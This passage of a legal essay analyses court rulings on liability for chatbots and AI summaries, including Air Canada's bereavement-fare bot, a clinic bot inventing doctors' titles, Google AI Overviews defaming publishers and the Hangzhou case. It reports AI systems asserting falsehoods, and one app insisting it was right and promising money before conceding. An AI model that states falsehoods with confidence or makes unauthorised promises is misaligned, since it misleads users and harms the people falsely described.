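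Mance's test avoids these problems, but it is less predictable. Everyone can see that a price 250 times the market price is an error, but reasonable traders might disagree about three times the price during a real crash, and whoever lost money would have an incentive to sue. By then the coins may belong to someone else. B2C2's software had already resold almost a third of the bitcoin on nine other exchanges before Quoine reversed the trades, although nobody argued that this prevented the reversal. Mance chose equity partly because it would let a court protect people who had since bought the coins. But English courts may not be able to adopt his solution, because the authorities seem on balance to reject any power in equity to undo a contract for unilateral mistake.

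Mance's result seems fairer on these facts, since B2C2 recognized within hours that a fault had caused its windfall. The majority's rule is still workable for exchanges, because an exchange can reserve the right to cancel absurd trades. Quoine had written such a clause, and would have been in a much stronger position if it had properly told its users about it.

### Systems that nobody programmed to give a particular answer

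The majority framed its test for deterministic algorithms because the test depends on tracing an output back to a person's choice. Boonen had picked the number 10 and could testify about why. The trial judge expected the law on knowledge to develop as new disputes arose, particularly over artificial intelligence that "could therefore be said to have a mind of its own", but he did not say what the rule for such a system should be.

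If a chatbot built on a language model names a price, there may be no programmer who chose it and could be asked about it. One company may have trained the model and another may have written its instructions, but nobody wrote the individual replies. Even if an operator could make the chatbot give the same reply to the same message every time, nobody would have chosen that reply, so determinism is not quite the right dividing line.

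Part of the majority's test would still work if a company learned that its AI trading system was profiting from other people's errors and left it running, because a court can look at what the company knew without examining how the software works. In Bockhorst, too, the insurer's employees knew of the accident before the computer's notice went out. Mance's test can be applied without a programmer, and he wrote that the law had to adapt to artificial intelligence as well as to algorithms.

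### Two deals with a car dealer's chatbot

*Digilandmall* is a better guide than *Quoine* when a person makes a deal with a company's chatbot and the company says that the price was a mistake. The problem is simpler in that situation because the court has to decide what the customer knew, and it can ask the customer.

Suppose a customer coaxes a dealer's chatbot into agreeing to sell him a new car for one dollar. The dealer could argue that no contract was formed, because no reasonable person would have taken the reply as a serious offer. Even if one was formed, the customer almost certainly knew that the dealer did not intend the price, and under Singapore law that would make the contract void. He would be in a worse position than the printer buyers, who had found a mistake but had not caused it. He might reply, relying on *Quoine*, that the dealer was mistaken only about how its software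 would behave. But B2C2's programmer had deliberately chosen its fallback price, while no one at the dealership chose the one-dollar price.

A real dispute in Toronto was much less clear. Carscoops' *He Thought He Beat A BMW Salesman On Price* (June 2026) relayed a CBC News report about Zack Giacomelli, who wanted to sell his 2021 BMW X3 back to the dealership, BMW Toronto. "Quinn" offered him C$27,162.79 by text, exactly what he still owed on his car loan. An employee then phoned to say that Quinn was a chatbot and the offer was not valid. The dealership put the car's value at closer to C$20,000. According to Canadian Auto Dealer's *It's okay to stub your toe* (2026), the chatbot had confused the loan balance with the purchase price. The dealership reinstated the offer after CBC contacted it, and Giacomelli accepted, so no court ruled on the dispute.

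The dealership would have had trouble proving that Giacomelli knew of the mistake. He said he thought he was dealing with a person, and the offer was about 36% above the dealership's own figure, whereas the S$66 printers were on sale for less than 2% of their usual price. The offer exactly matched his loan, which might have made him suspicious, but a dealer could plausibly offer to clear a customer's loan to get the car. Canadian law might favour the dealership somewhat more than Singapore's. The Singapore Court of Appeal said in *Digilandmall* that Canadian courts tend to merge the common-law and equitable rules, and have often granted relief when the other party only ought to have known of the error. Even so, it is hard to see why a private seller ought to have known that this price was wrong.

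Giacomelli might have had more difficulty showing that there was a contract at all. The Autopian's *BMW Dealership Honors Terrible Deal Made By Its AI Chatbot* adds that he responded to the offer by asking for C$28,000. Quinn reportedly answered that this "sounds reasonable" and suggested that he come in to "lock in today at 3:30". A counter-offer ordinarily rejects the original offer, so he could no longer accept the C$27,162.79. A court might have read Quinn's answer as an acceptance of C$28,000. It might equally have decided that nothing was final until the appointment, so the dealership could withdraw by phone, whether or not a chatbot had made the offer.

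## Liability for what chatbots and AI summaries say

Giacomelli's dispute with BMW Toronto was about an offer, but chatbots mostly give customers information. When that information is wrong, customers in common-law countries usually claim negligent misrepresentation. The best-known chatbot case of this kind is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), decided by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal.

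### A refund for a bereavement fare

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on November 11, 2022. The same day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked its chatbot about reduced fares for people travelling because of a death in the family. According to the chatbot, a customer who had "already travelled" could apply for the lower rate "within 90 days of the date your ticket was issued". Its answer linked the words "bereavement fares" to another page of the website, which ruled out requests made after the trip. Moffatt bought a ticket to Toronto and later a ticket back, and applied for the refund on November 17. An employee eventually admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but Air Canada did not pay the refund.

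Moffatt had no lawyer and never used the term "negligent misrepresentation", but Christopher Rivers, the tribunal member who decided the case, treated the claim that way. He found that Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care because it was selling a service to a consumer. The chatbot's answer plainly conflicted with the airline's policy. Air Canada replied that the correct rule was on the linked page, but it did not explain why that page was "inherently more trustworthy" than the chatbot, or why customers should check one part of its website against another. Rivers therefore found that the airline had been careless and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on the answer. He also accepted that Moffatt would not have flown at the last minute knowing that the full fare would apply.

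The finding of carelessness has the weakest support. Air Canada filed no evidence about the chatbot, so Rivers did not know how it had been built or tested. An airline that could show it regularly checked the chatbot's answers against its policies could have argued that it took reasonable care, although a mistake about a rule on the page the chatbot linked to would still suggest carelessness.

Air Canada argued, without giving reasons, that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers wrote that "in effect" this made the chatbot a separate legal entity, and called it "a remarkable submission". Many people remember the separate-entity claim as the airline's own argument, but it was Rivers's reading of the airline's case. He answered that the chatbot was just part of the website, and that Air Canada was responsible for all of it.

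He awarded C$650.88 in damages, based on a bereavement fare of C$380 each way before taxes and charges. That figure came from Moffatt's account of a phone call with the airline, which offered no other. Interest and the tribunal's fee brought the total to C$812.02. (Rivers made two C$10 slips in his arithmetic, both against Moffatt. On his own figures, the damages should have been C$670.88.)

The award compensated Moffatt for relying on a false statement rather than enforcing a promise, but it equaled what Air Canada would have owed if it had honored the chatbot's answer. Rivers did not really explain why the two amounts matched. If Moffatt would otherwise have stayed home, the bereavement fare is not obviously the right comparison. A simpler justification is that a customer who knew the rule would have asked for the reduced fare before flying.

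Courts do not have to follow a small-claims tribunal's decision. Air Canada relied on its tariff, the terms on which it carries passengers, but never filed the relevant part, and Rivers refused to accept the airline's description of a contract he had not seen. The case therefore did not settle whether a company's terms can exclude liability for its chatbot's answers.

### Doctors with invented titles

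A chatbot's operator can also lose in court when no customer has lost money. In Germany, the consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW sued Aesthetify in the Higher Regional Court of Hamm (4 UKl 3/25). Two doctors known publicly as Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick run the company, which offers cosmetic treatments. On April 3, 2025, its chatbot answered three questions about the doctors' qualifications. It described them as specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, then in "aesthetic medicine", then in "aesthetic treatments", and offered an appointment each time. Neither man had completed any specialist training, and the last two titles do not exist.

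Aesthetify switched the chatbot off as soon as the association complained. It then added an instruction to answer such questions neutrally and a filter that blocks the German word for a medical specialist. But it refused to sign a penalty-backed undertaking not to repeat the claims. The association sought an injunction under unfair competition law, which bans misleading commercial conduct. The association did not need to prove fault or loss.

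Aesthetify mainly argued that the answers were not its own conduct, because the chatbot worked autonomously from statistical probabilities and no human had decided on any particular answer. It also said that an outside firm had trained the chatbot only on Aesthetify's own texts, which contained nothing false about the two doctors.

On May 12, 2026, the Hamm judges ruled for the association. They relied on a 2021 decision of the Federal Court of Justice about software that assembled contracts from customers' answers. The judges acknowledged that this software combined blocks of text written by people, but it too had handled each request without any human decision. Because Aesthetify had chosen to use the chatbot and could limit its answers, the judges treated the chatbot as the company's technical means of communication, not as a third party whose wrongdoing the company had failed to prevent.

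The judges took the quick repair as proof that Aesthetify had enough control. This is not very convincing, since a filter for one word shows only that a company can block an error it already knows about. Their fallback reasoning is stronger. Even if Aesthetify were liable only for failing to take precautions, it should have expected patients to ask about the qualifications of its two best-known doctors and made sure the chatbot answered correctly before launching it. The judges left open what would happen if a user provoked a false answer with a slanted question.

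Aesthetify also argued that consumers know AI makes mistakes and would check its answers. The judges replied, without giving evidence, that many consumers especially trust computers. Their stronger argument was that Aesthetify would hardly have installed a chatbot if it had expected customers to distrust it.

The court ordered Aesthetify to stop or face a fine of up to €250,000, and to pay the association €260 for its warning letter. It also allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice. The judgment was still not final in June 2026, according to a summary by the law firm CMS, *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026).

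### A promise of 100,000 yuan

The Hangzhou Internet Court in China ruled for the operator of a general-purpose AI app in a case that became widely known in January 2026. According to Sixth Tone's *AI Developer Not Liable for Hallucination Errors*, a man surnamed Liang asked the app about a university in June 2025, and it described a campus that does not exist. When he objected, the app insisted that it was right and promised him 100,000 yuan (about $14,400) if it was wrong. After Liang showed it proof, the app conceded the error and suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. He sued the operator there for 9,999 yuan.

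Liang relied partly on the promise. *全国首例生成式AI“幻觉”引发侵权之诉* (2026), in the Chinese legal newspaper 浙江法治报, gives the fullest account of the court's response. The court held that the promise was not the company's declaration of intent. An AI has no legal personality, so it could not act as the company's agent or messenger. The company had not used the model to set or convey any intention to pay, and had never indicated that it would be bound by the model's output. Neither common understanding nor business custom gave Liang good reason to rely on a randomly generated promise.

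If a lack of legal personality were enough to prevent a contract, the ticket machine in Thornton could not have formed one either. The decision therefore depends on the other reasons, which might not protect a company that sets up a chatbot to quote prices or approve refunds. The German test from the airline case would probably have led to the same result for Liang, because a sensible person reading a chat about university admissions would not take a sudden offer of 100,000 yuan as a commitment by the company.

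Liang also claimed that the false information had made him miss a chance to apply and spend money checking it. According to the law firm King & Wood Mallesons in CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI“Hallucinations* (2026), the court ruled in December 2025 that the app was a service, not a product, so the company was liable only if it was at fault. Providers must keep out content that the law prohibits, warn users prominently that answers may be wrong, and use the industry's usual methods to improve accuracy. They do not have to guarantee that every answer is true. The court would expect more for uses such as healthcare or psychological counselling.

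This company had put warnings on the welcome page, in the user agreement and in the chat interface. It had also used retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system looks up documents before it answers. The court found no fault, no proof of loss, and no sign that the invented campus had affected Liang's application. Neither side appealed.

The law firm DLA Piper (2026) reads *Moffatt* and the Hamm judgment as early signs that judges will treat a chatbot's statements like static text. The Hangzhou ruling does not fit that pattern. Proof of loss explains part of the difference, since Moffatt had overpaid and Liang could show no loss, but the association in Hamm won without showing any. The distinction between a promise and mere information also explains little, because Liang lost over both the chatbot's promise and the information it gave.

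The chatbots' purposes explain the outcomes better. Air Canada and Aesthetify used theirs to deal with their own customers. The false answers concerned the airline's refund rule and the clinic's doctors, which each company knew about and could check. The Hangzhou company ran an assistant that takes questions on any subject, and the court stressed how little of the output the company could foresee or control. The company would have had a harder case if the app had falsely offered a discount on its own subscription.

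### False statements about other people

A chatbot's mistakes can also harm people who never used it. They have not accepted its terms or seen its warnings, and they may learn of a false accusation only when someone else repeats it.

On May 28, 2026, Munich Regional Court I granted two related publishing companies an interim injunction against Google (LG München I, 26 O 869/26). Google's search box suggested searching for the name of the publishers' online shop together with the German word for "scam". Users who ran that search saw an AI Overview, Google's AI-generated summary, which began with "Yes" and described the business as known for dubious practices, such as luring customers into subscriptions. The system had confused the publishers with other firms. The first source it listed was a law firm's warning that did not mention the publishers.

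Google argued that it was only passing on other websites' content. Under earlier rulings of the Federal Court of Justice, a search engine has to act on a link only after someone reports an obvious violation of the law. The EU's Digital Services Act gives similar protection to companies that store other people's content. The Munich judges held that neither protection applied, because the overview was Google's own statement. The overview had its own wording and structure, and some of its accusations appeared in none of the linked pages. Only Google could influence the algorithms, and it could check a summary against its sources without contacting anyone.

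Google also argued that users could follow the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The judges compared the overview to a newspaper's front page. A publisher is liable for a false headline that makes sense by itself, even if the reader could learn the truth inside the paper. The overview contained no hint that it might be unreliable, and it would be of little use if people had to check every source.

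The judges were also concerned that the victims would otherwise have nobody to sue, because the linked websites had never made the accusation and Google would have had to act only if the falsehood was obvious. This is the best argument in the judgment, but it does not cover everything the court banned. Some of the complaints, such as ignored letters, may have come from customer reviews. The judges held Google responsible for those too, because it had reworded them and could not show that they were true.

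The ruling is narrower than it may appear. The judges were willing to consider a duty to check that arises only after a complaint, but the publishers had complained in February 2026 and Google had not checked. The judges also refused two of the requests, one because the publishers had not disproved a statement that they worked with a certain debt collector, and the other because the statement did not appear in the overviews.

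Tech Times' *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable* (2026) reported on June 12 that Google would appeal. Interim injunction cases cannot reach Germany's Federal Court of Justice, so the court could rule on Google's liability only in a full lawsuit.

On June 1, 2026, days after the Munich judgment, Berlin Regional Court II (52 O 62/26 eV) took a different view and rejected trademark and unfair-competition claims over AI-generated search results. *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), an article by the law firm Grünecker, reports that the Berlin judges thought users understand such text as a summary of other websites, for which the search engine only provides the technical framework. Grünecker finds this closer to the traditional European distinction between publishers and intermediaries. The rulings do not directly conflict, because the legal claims were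 different, but the judges disagreed about what an ordinary user thinks a summary is. The Berlin view is reasonable when a summary accurately repeats a page, because the victim can sue whoever wrote the page, but it works badly when the system has invented the accusation.

A third court has since ruled against Google. *Google haftet für den KI-Modus* (Pfitzer, 2026) describes an interim injunction from Aachen Regional Court over AI Mode, a part of Google's search that writes longer answers. AI Mode had attributed another former professor's criminal conviction and employment disputes to a doctor. The doctor complained to Google on the day he found out, August 28, 2026, and Google replied that it would take no action.

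### The case OpenAI won

An American trial court in Gwinnett County, Georgia, reached a very different result in *Walters v. OpenAI* in May 2025. A journalist, Frederick Riehl, had asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving a gun-rights group. The summary falsely described Mark Walters, a radio host who had nothing to do with the lawsuit, as accused of embezzling the group's money. Riehl soon established that the accusation was false and never published it. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation.

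Judge Tracie Cason ruled for OpenAI without a trial, on several independent grounds. She held that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as fact. ChatGPT had told him that it could not open the document, OpenAI warned users about errors, and Riehl had not believed the accusation. Walters had also failed to show negligence. He argued in effect that it was careless to release a system known to make mistakes, but Cason thought this would make OpenAI liable no matter how much care it took. As a public figure, Walters also had to show that OpenAI knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth, but he could not. He also conceded that he had suffered no actual loss.

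Much of the difference between Walters's case and the Munich case comes from the remedies sought. The publishers wanted a court order to stop Google repeating a statement, for which German law requires neither fault nor loss, while Walters wanted damages. The only person known to have read the false statement about Walters also realized it was wrong, whereas Google showed its overviews to members of the public who searched for the publishers. A claimant who had lost customers because of a false AI summary would have a much better case than Walters, even in Georgia.

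Courts disagree about warnings. In Georgia, the warnings affected how a reasonable reader would understand the output, and in Hangzhou they helped show that the company had been careful. The courts in Hamm and Munich were not persuaded by the argument that everybody knows AI makes mistakes, but neither had to consider a prominent warning next to the answer. Such a warning makes sense on a general-purpose assistant but is much less persuasive from an airline that invites customers to ask about refunds. In *Durber*, the High Court would not let general terms override what the game told the player, and a court might treat a disclaimer buried in a chatbot's terms the same way. A warning to the user helps the person a false statement is about only if it makes readers less likely to believe the statement.

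### What California's AB 316 rules out

California has barred the argument that Aesthetify tried. Assembly Bill 316, in force since January 1, 2026, added section 1714.46 to the state's Civil Code. Under that section, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

Operators are not liable for everything their systems produce. The claimant must still prove every element of the claim. The defendant may present evidence that the AI did not cause the loss or that nobody could have foreseen the loss. It may also argue that someone else, such as the developer or the claimant, was partly at fault, and raise any other defence the law allows.

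Under a rule like this, Aesthetify could not have relied on its chatbot's autonomy, and Air Canada could not have made the argument Rivers attributed to it. OpenAI would still have won against Walters, because none of its successful arguments depended on blaming ChatGPT. The Hangzhou company would probably also have kept its defences to the false-information claim. Such a rule would not settle Liang's claim on the promise, because the California law is about harm and does not cover when a chatbot's words bind its operator to a contract.
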